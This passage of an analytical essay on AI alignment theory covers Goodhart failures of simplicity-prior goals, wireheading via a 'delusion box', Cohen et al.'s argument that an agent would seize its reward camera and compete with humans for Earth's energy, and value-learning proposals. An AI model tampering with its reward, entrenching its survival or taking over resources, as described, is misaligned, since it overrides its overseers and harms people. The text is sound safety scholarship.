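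Allowing only natural machines, such as a plain interpreter for an ordinary programming language, rules out the most contrived examples, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the scrambling machine unnatural. But two natural machines can still differ by 90 bits. To guarantee the same result for the inscription on both, the designer would need two translation programs, one in each direction, with a combined length of less than 90 bits, or about 11 characters of text.

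Defenders of Solomonoff prediction also answer worries about the choice of machine by pointing out that predictions made with different machines converge as data accumulates. They add that although the method is uncomputable, it has computable approximations. These replies conflict because different computable approximations don't always converge with each other. A forecaster must choose between a method nobody can run and one whose predictions may always depend on the machine. An idealised reasoner can run the uncomputable method, but convergence doesn't help with a goal, because evidence doesn't correct goals.

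We can also measure the damage by treating the machine's quirks as noise. Suppose some ideal set of address lengths would match the designers' care exactly, and the lengths on the chosen machine differ from it by a normally distributed number of bits, with a standard deviation of 10. About one address in 44 is then at least 20 bits too short, which makes its weight at least about a million times too high. Since each bit doubles or halves the weight, these errors follow a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. An agent that searches for the highest weights will therefore mostly find errors, which is the most damaging form of regressional failure, unless the designers' care varies just as widely.

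Dai's posts from 2007 reject the idea that one universal machine could be the correct one. There are infinitely many, and Dai couldn't say what would justify preferring one. Computation is also only a small part of mathematics. Dai tried replacing programs with descriptions in set theory, which covers more, but then had to ask which set theory to use. *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (Dai, 2007) also warns that an AI built on the universal distribution could never accept that anything uncomputable exists, whatever it observed. Similarly, no program simulates an uncomputable world exactly, so under a goal of m(x), the happiness of people in such a world would count only as far as some computable world resembled theirs.

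### Happiness is not all that people value

Suppose the first three premises were true and the agent did maximise happiness. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) use a thought experiment to ask whether people would like the result. An all-powerful genie will return in fifty years and ask for a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe, exactly as stated and without exceptions. Muehlhauser and Helm consider several simple moral theories as possible answers.

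| Principle | What a literal maximiser might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill the universe with the smallest possible minds, each repeating one very pleasant experience |
| Minimise suffering | Kill everybody painlessly |
| Satisfy people's desires | Rewire people's brains so that they are fully satisfied lying on the ground |

The last of these, changing people's desires, is easier than satisfying them, because the desires are inconsistent and conflict with one another, so no world could satisfy them all. For pleasure, Muehlhauser and Helm also consider a definition from neuroscience. In one account, certain "hedonic hotspots" in the brain add a pleasurable gloss to sensations that are not pleasant in themselves. An agent with this definition could apply the gloss to a single, easily supplied experience, such as lying still. A happiness string based on the same research would have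 the same weakness.

Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that human values are complex and hard to specify, citing research on motivation and moral judgment. Their thought experiments show that several simple theories leave out things people value, but not how many bits a complete statement of V would take. Perhaps nobody has found the right short theory yet, or perhaps a short program could identify V indirectly by referring to the people who hold it. But a designer who has to choose a string x today has no such theory, and the universal distribution doesn't supply what x leaves out. It gives more weight to shorter programs that output x, regardless of how much of what people value x covers.

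Adding strings for other values has limited use. Let x₁ describe happiness and x₂ friendship, and let U = m(x₁) + m(x₂). An address that can hold either string adds the same weight whichever it holds. If the friendship string takes slightly less engraving, the agent will put friendship everywhere and ignore happiness. Maximising the smaller of the two weights would force it to include both, as with paperclips and staples. But the agent could still put happiness and friendship in separate places, making some people happy but friendless and others miserable despite having friends. Much of what people value lies in combinations, so the list of strings would have to cover those too.

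One string that describes an entire good world includes all the combinations, but only as they occur in that world. Other worlds that are just as good score nothing. If the agent tried to build the described world, it would also have a reason to stop its inhabitants from doing anything not in the description, such as taking up the violin, because the world would then no longer match.

The values that the strings leave out compete with happiness for limited resources, as beauty does in Neth's example, so the agent will eventually sacrifice them. This is an extremal failure, and it can occur without inscriptions or strange reference machines.

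An agent that maximises m(x) can do so with steel plates, so people can hope for little more from it than from the agent that wants paperclips. Slepnev suggests that such an agent might at least be better than one with no regard for people, which would be plausible if the first three premises were true.

### When U and V would agree

U = m(x) ranks the agent's options exactly as V does if three conditions hold:

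1. The agent can make a program output x only by making somebody happy.
2. The programs that read x from a happy moment have a total weight proportional to how much the designers care about that moment, and nothing the agent does can disturb the proportion.
3. The agent's choices affect nothing else that the designers value.

A sufficiently limited agent can meet these conditions. Suppose it decides only how many of a thousand patients receive a treatment that makes them happy, the designers care about all the patients equally, and every patient's address is 150 bits long. Each treatment adds 2^(−250) to the weight of x, so U ranks the options by the number of patients treated, as the designers do. If the agent gets an internet connection, it can order an engraved plate, and the first condition fails.

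If the same action is best in every world, the agent will choose it whatever positive weights it gives the worlds. The designers' uncertainty about the correct weights matters only when helping people in one world means neglecting people in another.

In the version with a recogniser, R would have to return the correct value for every history the agent could bring about, including histories unlike any its designers had in mind. It would also have to count everything they value, not only happiness. A designer with such an R would already have specified V for each individual world, and the universal distribution would determine only how much weight each world gets relative to the others.

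## Reward signals and utility functions in AIXI-like agents

Writing a recogniser that gives every history its correct value would be extremely hard, and reward lets designers avoid it. They watch what the agent does and send it a high number when they like the result, so they can reward things they recognise but can't define, such as a well-run hospital. U is then the total reward the agent receives, and V is what the designers hope to get by sending it.

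AIXI chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward. The source of a reward doesn't affect the total, so a reward of 1 from a grateful patient counts the same as a reward of 1 that the agent sends itself.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" that can rewrite the agent's observations before they arrive. The agent programs the box as part of each action and can use it to set its own reward to 1, the maximum.

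Let P be the agent's probability that it has such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work if it does. Using the box is worth at least P per cycle. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if honest work earns a perfect reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is 0.67, and if it earns 0.9, the threshold is 0.91. Higher rewards for honest work delay the switch but don't prevent it. Only an average reward of 1 would remove the incentive to switch, but always sending a 1 would teach the agent nothing about what its designers want. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists, and they describe their reasoning as arguments rather than full proofs.

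Researchers call this behaviour wireheading. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) traces the name to 1950s experiments in which rats went without food to keep stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a grid with one tile where an agent can replace all its future rewards with the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 10^16, which is larger than any reward elsewhere in the grid.

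Wireheading is a causal Goodhart failure because the agent raises U by a route that bypasses V. According to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), the way to fix this is to build a system in which the agent can't control the measurement, rather than to describe the task better.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a wireheading agent is not necessarily harmless if the environment can rewrite its code. In their simplified case, the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that sets its reward to 0 forever. The original program can get a reward of 1 in every cycle for as long as it exists, so maximising reward amounts to surviving. The delusion box can change the reward while leaving the rest of the observation intact, so the agent can still watch for threats.

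Standard AIXI would miss some of these threats because none of its hypotheses contain AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this limitation by using hypotheses about whole universes, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

### Does reward come from the world or the sensor?

Ring and Orseau's agent already believes that its delusion box exists. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced agent would discover for itself that it can control its reward. Cohen explains their assumptions one at a time in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

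The argument starts by giving the designers something they could never have, a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced:

- **Box hypothesis:** the reward equals the number on the box.
- **Camera hypothesis:** the reward equals the number the camera sees.

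The camera has always pointed at the box, so the discrepancy between U and V has been zero in every case so far, and no past data can separate the two hypotheses. The argument then needs six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent thinks of hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth more than the test costs.
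3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. Tests are cheap.
5. In a world with enough possible actions, some plan would give the agent lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four premises imply that the agent takes both hypotheses seriously and tests them, for example by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would then match the number on the paper, which would refute the box hypothesis. From then on, the agent would care only about what the camera sees.

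The last two premises make this disastrous. A sheet of paper with a 1 on it gives the agent the maximum reward, but somebody might take the paper away. The agent can always use more energy to reduce such risks, say from one in a million to one in ten million. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and his co-authors list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans as possible threats to the camera. They conclude that the agent would compete with us for all the usable energy on Earth, including what we need to grow food.

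The magic box serves only to separate this problem from the difficulty of measuring V. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a more ordinary case, in which the reward may depend on the operators' satisfaction or on the number somebody enters at a keyboard. An agent that simply maximises expected reward benefits from taking over the keyboard once to find out which.

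### What a 10-bit difference does

The premises about thinking of hypotheses and planning rationally hold for AIXI by definition. The premise about bias becomes a question of program length.

If the shortest program for the box hypothesis is 10 bits shorter than the one for the camera hypothesis, the shorter program has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight. Both programs predict the past perfectly, so the odds stay at about 1,000 to 1 however much data of the same kind AIXI collects.

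AIXI will still run the test at these odds if enough cycles remain. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per cycle, control of the camera would earn 1, and running the test means giving up one cycle's reward. The test has a 1 in 1,025 chance of adding 0.4 to the reward in every later cycle, so it raises the expected total if more than 0.6 × 1,025/0.4, or about 1,540, cycles remain.

| Extra bits in the camera program | Odds against it | Cycles needed for the test to pay | At one cycle per second |
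|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 1,540 | 26 minutes |
| 20 | about a million to 1 | 1.6 million | 18 days |
| 40 | about a trillion to 1 | 1.6 trillion | 52,000 years |

Each extra bit doubles the required time. A 40-bit difference would protect us from an agent that plans for a century but not from one that plans for a million years. A change of reference machine could easily create or remove such a difference. Cohen also notes that the argument fails for an agent that counts only its next few rewards.

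The premise about bias is the easiest to attack, and Cohen gives a case where it is false. A chess program could consider two hypotheses about its reward. The first is that it gets the reward for winning. The second is that a computer on a planet called Earth simulates the chess game and sends the reward when it records a win. The second hypothesis is so much longer that a rational agent would never test it, and it is hard to see how chess moves could test it anyway.

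The objection works for chess because the agent can predict everything it sees without knowing that Earth exists. An agent that works in a hospital has to model people, computers and cameras anyway. If it also receives the camera's images, every program that predicts them already contains the camera's address. The camera hypothesis can reuse that address, while the box hypothesis has to specify a second location. For such an agent, the camera program might even be shorter. The argument is therefore strongest for the general-purpose agents people most want to build.

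Designers could try to lengthen the camera program, for example by occasionally holding up a false number and pressing a button that cancels the reward. The camera hypothesis would then need an extra clause about the button, while the box hypothesis would stay the same. Cohen thinks it would be worth studying whether enough such complications could make the agent ignore the camera hypothesis.

Another objection comes from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that training uses reward to select among possible agents, and that the selected agent need not care about reward or even know about it. In the interview, Cohen replies that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and that it can tamper with whatever it treats this way. This dispute is about what training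 produces, so it doesn't affect AIXI, which is defined to choose actions only by their expected reward.

### Utility functions over histories

An alternative to sending rewards is to give the agent a utility function, which it uses to evaluate histories itself. This helps only if a history contains the information needed to judge how good it is.

Suppose designers want an agent to rescue a princess, so they assign high utility to image sequences that show a rescue. The agent can produce those images with a video game. Ring and Orseau's second agent has a goal of this type, defined entirely by its observations, and it uses the delusion box too.

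The designers could instead score complete program histories, as the recogniser R does, but with a separate utility function u_q for each program q that fits the agent's experience. These histories include events the agent never sees, so u_q can assign a low value to any history in which the agent fools itself. A utility function over observations could produce the same choices, because the designers could average the u_q for each sequence of observations. But using the u_q directly lets them write down their preferences about princesses without working out which images are good evidence of a rescue, although they still have to recognise a princess in every program.

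In the practical version Hibbard proposes, the agent first infers a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then computes utility from the state of that model. The designers describe what they care about, for example "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for a match in its model.

In one of Hibbard's examples, three switches follow a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent sees two of the switches and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. Hibbard proves that it won't, because its utility depends on the third switch's actual position, and overwriting would hide the disruptions and make its guesses worse.

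Hibbard admits that he shows this only by example and does not prove it for a broad class of agents. The description may also match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) split the state of the world into an inner state and a delusion, which is whatever the agent has done to its sensors. They require utility to depend only on the inner state. The delusion then drops out of the expected utility, so the agent gains nothing by fooling itself directly.

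A utility function over states can still fail this condition. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, utility is the reward after any tampering, so an agent that maximises it will fix its sensor at 1. This function also fits every reward the agent receives, which is a problem for agents that have to learn their utility function.

### Good predictions can give wrong utilities

Even if the designers write every u_q correctly, they face a harder problem. AIXI keeps programs that predict its observations, whether or not those programs are right about the things the designers value.

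AIXI selects programs for how well they predict what its sensors will show. This may not matter much if one of the programs describes the true world. But AIXI considers only computable worlds, and the real one might contain AIXI itself, which is uncomputable. The programs that survive are then only approximations. Suppose the sensors show images of patients, and two programs predict every image equally well. One is also right about how much pain the patients feel, while the other is wrong about this but 30 bits shorter. The shorter program has about a billion times the weight, so it dominates the agent's decisions, and future images won't change the ratio because both programs predict them equally well.

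Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that inaccurate models cause simpler disasters than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. This is true, but an agent can discover that kind of mistake by looking more closely at the pistol, whereas it can't discover an error that makes no difference to anything it observes.

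The fitness tracker shows how much a utility function can repair. Suppose the agent can reach every part of the system.

| What U depends on | A plan that scores well |
|---|---|
| The number that reaches the agent | Rewrite the number on its way in |
| The number in the tracker's memory | Edit the memory, or put the tracker on the dog |
| The steps the owner takes | Keep the owner walking until they collapse |
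| The owner's health (V) | Suggest a swim |

Replacing reward with a utility function over the modelled world removes the agent's incentive to tamper with its reward signal. If the designers define utility by the owner's actual steps instead of the tracker's count, they also remove the incentive to put the tracker on the dog. Steps are still only a proxy for health, and a utility function cannot correct for that difference until somebody can define health.

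If an agent's utility depends on what people say they value, the agent can still increase its utility by changing the people. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator and treats it as separate from self-delusion. Hibbard proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so that the agent gains nothing by making future people easier to please.

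### When a hypothesis stops predicting

Wyeth and Hutter take up a further question about utility functions over histories. Some programs in AIXI's mixture predict a few observations and then run forever without producing another, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. After any history, the probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1.

One reading is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies. The history ends there, and the designers have to assign it a utility. Under ordinary reward, that utility is the total reward so far, as if every later reward were 0. Another reading is that the missing probability represents ignorance, where something will happen next but this hypothesis doesn't predict what.

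For the second reading, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which averages utilities even when probabilities don't add up to 1. Here it gives each unfinished history the utility of its worst possible continuation.

They give an example in which the agent chooses 1 or 2 in every cycle and gets that number as its reward. Whenever it chooses 2, there is a 50% chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t counts for 2^(−t) of its face value. Always choosing 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. Under the death reading, always choosing 2 is worth

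2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + …) = 2/3,

so the safe policy wins.

Under the ignorance reading, the worst case after the predictions stop is a reward of 1 in every later cycle, since the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. An agent that has collected k rewards of 2 by then gets a total of 2 − 2^(−k). The average over k is 4/3, so always choosing 2 is the best policy.

Subtracting 3 from every reward shows another difference between the readings.

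| Rewards for choosing 1 or 2 | Death: always 1 | Death: always 2 | Ignorance: always 1 | Ignorance: always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| −2 or −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −2 | −5/3 |

In an ordinary decision problem, this subtraction would change nothing. Under the death reading, it reverses the agent's choice, because an early death spares the agent further negative rewards. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter on suicidal agents. Under the ignorance reading, always choosing 2 is still better by 1/3. Designers who use the death reading therefore have to decide how good or bad it is for the agent to die. Setting that value to zero without considering the other rewards can make the agent put too much weight on survival or seek death.

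Wyeth and Hutter prove several results about the two readings:

- Any set of incomplete predictions corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, in which the missing probability is the chance that the history ends at that point. The death reading is therefore mathematically sound.
- If rewards are never negative and can be 0, both readings give the usual value of a policy. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which is the same as death.
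- An optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function.
- Under the ignorance reading, a program can approximate a policy's value from below with estimates that only rise, provided that it can approximate the utilities and predictions in the same way. Under the death reading this can fail, for example when rewards may be negative.

The last result supports the ignorance reading, though Wyeth and Hutter say it doesn't directly improve the known approximations to AIXI. They also point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

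They also know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches any real chance of death. A program can stop predicting because it is stuck in a loop, which is no evidence that anyone is about to unplug the computer. Solomonoff ignored programs that have stopped and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the example with rewards of 1 and 2, this would make always choosing 2 worth exactly 2. The same policy with the same rewards can therefore be worth 2/3, 4/3 or 2, depending on how the designers treat programs that never finish.

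## Inferring a goal from behaviour with a simplicity prior

Designers could have the agent infer V from evidence about people, such as their behaviour, instead of writing it out themselves. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed such an agent, called a value learner. The encyclopaedia entry *Value learning* describes it as a maximiser comparable to AIXI that considers all possible utility functions and weights each by its probability.

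### A posterior over utility functions

For each action, the value learner computes

Σ P(h | past, action) · Σ P(u | h) · u(h),

where the outer sum runs over complete histories h and the inner sum over utility functions u. It works like AIXI except that an average over candidates for V replaces the total reward. The designers still have to specify P(u | h), which determines what counts as evidence about V. With the universal distribution as the prior, the weight of u after evidence D is

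P(u | D) ∝ 2^(−K(u)) · P(D | u),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Enough evidence can make a complex V more probable than a simple one. Suppose "more steps" takes 20 bits to specify and "better health" takes 50. "More steps" then starts with 2^30 times the weight of "better health". If each evening's behaviour is twice as likely from somebody who values health as from somebody who values steps, the odds are even after 30 evenings, and after another 20 they favour health by about a million to one. This works only because the behaviour has a different probability under each goal.

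P(D | u) must also account for how the evidence arose. If saying "I want the sofa" always counts as evidence that the speaker wants it, even under threat, an agent that can easily provide sofas will threaten people until they say those words.

### What links values to behaviour

The likelihood P(D | u) is the probability that a person with utility function u would behave as in D. The universal distribution doesn't supply this probability, because it depends on how well people pursue what they value.

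One option is to assume that people always choose what is best for them, but then a single mistake gives V a likelihood of zero. Researchers more often assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose each option with a probability proportional to e^u, where u is the option's utility. This allows for random slips but treats a regular mistake as a preference. Suppose somebody wants to get up at seven but presses the snooze button nine mornings out of ten. The agent would infer from the 9 to 1 odds that snoozing is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than getting up. Another thousand mornings like these would only make it more confident in this figure.

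*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that people improve with practice. In one version, the person's average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks to zero. In another, their behaviour gradually approaches noisy rationality. The paper proves guarantees for several inference methods in these settings and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Early mistakes then distort the inference less, but a mistake that somebody never stops making, such as pressing the snooze button, still looks like a preference.

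### Inferring goals from physical objects

A value learner also has to know whose behaviour to study, and physics does not come with a list of agents. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, therefore tries to assign goals to every object in a world made of cells, like the Game of Life. A structure s is any finite set of cells with their states, and Bayes' theorem gives

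P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s).

Here P(u) is the simplicity prior, and P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent would have chosen this structure to maximise u. The full formula also includes the time at which the structure exists, which is left out here.

Suppose a structure has ten cells, each on or off, which gives 1,024 possible structures. The imagined agent picks at random among those that best serve its goal.

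| Goal | K(u) | Structures that serve it best | P(s given u) | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a lamp lit | 12 | 4 | 2^(−2) | 2^(−14) |
| Increase entropy | 6 | all 1,024 | 2^(−10) | 2^(−16) |
| Be exactly this structure | 16 | 1 | 1 | 2^(−16) |

If these are the only candidates, the lamp gets two thirds of the weight. Entropy is a simple goal, but it explains nothing about this structure because any other structure would have served that goal equally well. The goal of being exactly this structure explains it perfectly but takes more bits to specify.

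A structure's welfare is the average of u(h) over all utility functions, weighted by P(u | s). Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every structure that ever exists. He expects that for meaningless structures, most of the weight will fall on constant utility functions, which don't affect any decision. But he admits that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. Calculating the likelihood also requires an agreed theory of rational choice, and decision theorists disagree about cases such as Newcomb's problem.

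Another difficulty is scale. The functions u and 2u represent the same preferences, but 2u counts for twice as much in the total. Short programs can also multiply u by enormous numbers, so the sum fails to converge, as in de Blanc's theorems. Oesterheld mentions limiting utilities to a range such as 0 to 1, which would make the sum converge.

### Finding the user with PreDCA

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, uses a similar score to find the particular people an AI should help. *PreDCA*, a summary of a talk by Kosoy, defines an agent's competence at a goal u as

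g = −log₂ (chance that a random policy does at least as well on u as the agent's own policy).

If one random policy in a million does as well, g is about 20. The probability that the agent has goal u is proportional to 2^(g − K(u)), which is 2^(−K(u)) divided by the chance that a random policy does as well. The difference g − K(u) also measures how agent-like a program is. In the ten-cell example, g is 8 for the lamp, 0 for entropy and 10 for being exactly this structure. The scores are −4, −6 and −6, which gives the same ranking as Oesterheld's formula. All are negative, so each goal takes more bits to specify than it explains.

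The AI then looks for its precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. Many programs could have produced a precursor's behaviour, and the AI picks the one with the highest g − K(u). To find its user, it looks for a precursor that was close to it when it started and has a g in the human range. It then maximises the utility function that the user had before the AI started. Like Hibbard's safeguard, this is meant to stop the AI from changing the user's mind.

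The AI decides whether a program is running in the world by checking whether the world would look different if the program had a different output. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that this test also picks out programs that aren't running. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a formal system, and another searches for a proof that there is none. If either succeeds, the other must fail, so a world that contains only one of them also contains information about the other's output. The critique also raises the concern that human biases may be too numerous and systematic for the method to separate from values.

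### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make this worry precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

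They assume that the agent knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation cannot help. Even then, every reward function is compatible with π, because a planner can ignore its input and always return π.

An agent that knows only π therefore can't rule out a large loss. Suppose it must choose between two actions, with rewards between −1 and 1. Whichever it picks, some reward function gives that action −1 and the other 1, a loss of 2 compared with the best choice. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum.

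They compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. In terms of probability, the likelihood of a policy given R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over all planners p,

and it has no value until somebody specifies P(p). The natural suggestion is to use a simplicity prior for planners too.

### Bea's evenings

Suppose Bea chooses each evening between swimming and staying on the sofa. She swims at weekends and stays on the sofa on weekdays, and this policy takes 20 bits to describe. A greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and an anti-greedy planner picks the one with the lowest. The lengths in the table are illustrative.

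| Planner | Reward | Length in bits | What an agent with this reward would choose for Bea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: always returns Bea's policy | 0 for everything | 25 | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever Bea's policy prescribes | 32 | Her present routine |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever Bea's policy prescribes | 34 | The reverse of her routine |
| Greedy at weekends, anti-greedy on weekdays | 1 for a swim | 36 | A swim every evening |
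| Greedy on weekdays, anti-greedy at weekends | 1 for the sofa | 36 | The sofa every evening |

Every pair predicts Bea's behaviour perfectly. Perhaps she wants to swim every day but is too tired after work, or she would rather stay at home but friends drag her to the pool at weekends. Apart from the indifferent pair, the pairs in the table cover all four combinations of weekday and weekend preferences.

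The indifferent pair has the most weight, but it doesn't affect the agent's choice because its reward is always zero. If a 36-bit pair has a weight of 1, the greedy pair has a weight of 16 and the anti-greedy pair has 4. On weekdays the sofa therefore gets a weight of 17 and a swim gets 5, so the agent leaves Bea on the sofa. If she really wanted to swim, the agent would be wrong five evenings a week, and no amount of watching her would change its choice. On a reference machine where the program that gives a reward of 1 for a swim was 6 bits shorter, the agent would choose a swim every evening.

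### Why the degenerate pairs are short

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate, and prove that these pairs are always among the simplest. Let c be the length of the longest piece of fixed code used below.

1. Take the shortest program for π. A fixed piece of code turns it into a planner that returns π whatever its input. Adding a reward of zero gives the indifferent pair, with a length of at most K(π) + c.
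2. Another piece of code turns π into a reward function that gives 1 to the action π would take and 0 to any other. The greedy planner only needs a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. This pair's length is also at most K(π) + c.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner choose the lowest value instead gives the anti-greedy pair, again within K(π) + c.
4. Anybody who has a compatible pair can compute π by applying the planner to the reward. Every compatible pair therefore has a length of at least K(π) − c.

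The degenerate pairs are therefore at most 2c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, however complicated the person is. Similarly, for any compatible pair (p, R), reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner undo the reversal produces the same behaviour, so the opposite reward function needs only a constant number of extra bits.

This depends on a reasonable reference machine, on which these conversions are short. On a contrived machine, a single bit could encode the correct pair. Penalising long running times doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex. This would rule out the three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

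### Is the reasonable pair longer?

The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are short. The simplicity prior favours them only if the reasonable pair, which matches human judgements about what a person wants and where they go wrong, is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer and give several arguments.

A reasonable pair contains a lot of information about mistakes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair has to specify how far every such bias moves every decision. The degenerate pairs don't need this information, because the person never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and every action is a mistake under the anti-greedy pair.

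People also disagree about which actions are mistakes. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in a 1984 study. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing a pair means resolving all such disputes, and π alone isn't enough to resolve them. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour, and they haven't found one.

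The chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity makes the question exact. Because π follows from any compatible pair,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π), up to a constant,

where the last term is the number of extra bits needed to find the pair once the shortest program for π is known. The complexity of human behaviour is in K(π), which every compatible pair has to pay for. What matters is how many *extra* bits it takes to separate Bea's values from her mistakes.

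### The reply that Occam's razor is enough

A critic on the Alignment Forum replied that the argument proves too much, since it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the world by applying laws to initial conditions. They could also use an empty starting state with a law that lists everything that happens, or put the whole history into the initial conditions and have a law that does nothing. These degenerate explanations are only a constant longer than the shortest description of the history, yet most people trust that they can find the real laws by favouring simplicity.

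The critic also pointed out that the intended pair might be the shortest way to produce π. The degenerate pairs contain a program for π, and if the shortest such program applied the intended planner to the intended reward, they would contain the intended pair plus some extra code. With 20 bits of extra code, each would have about a millionth of the intended pair's weight. Armstrong and Mindermann's first argument doesn't exclude this, because the intended pair could be very complex and still be the simplest explanation of π.

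Armstrong answered that predicting the world is like learning π, which a simplicity prior can do, and which a physicist with unlimited data and reasoning power could finish. Inferring preferences, on his account, is like deciding which parts of π are mistakes, which somebody who already knew π would still have to do. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly argues that people usually ascribe beliefs and goals to one another to predict behaviour, but a value learner ascribes preferences in order to satisfy them, and a good way to predict somebody need not give plausible preferences. The critic was not persuaded, since physicists also separate laws from initial conditions to work out what would have happened if things had been different.

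Armstrong's stronger answer is that a reasonable pair determines both π and the size of the mistake in every situation. Unless some short program can compute the mistakes from π, this extra information must make the pair longer than π. Nobody has found such a program, which is evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

The critic is right that the paper leaves this gap, but the intended pair is unlikely to fill it. The shortest program for Bea's behaviour probably simulates her brain, or the physics that produced it, and nothing in a brain is labelled "planner" or "reward". Suppose this program takes 5,000 bits, the degenerate pairs add 50, and the intended pair adds 300 to define which brain processes count as values and which as errors. Each degenerate pair then has 2^250 times as much weight as the intended pair. The critic also suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient, partly because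 the simplest explanation of a person probably won't divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

### How Kosoy's score treats regular mistakes

PreDCA avoids some degenerate pairs by design. An anti-greedy agent would do worse than random policies at its own goal, so its g would be close to zero. But the goal "do exactly what π prescribes" gets the highest possible g and has a complexity of only K(π) plus a constant.

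Suppose Bea faces 10,000 equally important choices between two options, and V takes 100 bits to specify. She chooses wrongly in 1,000 cases, all because of one habit that takes 50 bits to describe.

- **Score for V:** about 2^4,684 of the 2^10,000 possible policies do at least as well as hers, so g is about 5,316 and the score is about 5,216.
- **Score for copying her policy:** g is 10,000. Her policy takes 150 bits (V plus the habit), and turning it into a goal takes perhaps 20 more, so the score is 9,830.

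Copying her habits scores about 4,600 bits better than V. The score treats her 1,000 mistakes as random, whereas a program for her policy describes the habit only once. This supports the concern in the critique about systematic biases. Kosoy expects the utility functions of imperfect agents to be somewhat ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity can probably be resolved.

An agent whose goal is to copy Bea's policy would act like her in familiar situations, where most of her choices are good. It would also repeat all her mistakes. If it put her somewhere terrible, it would still get a full score as long as she did what π prescribes there, which is an extremal Goodhart failure.

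### What designers would have to add

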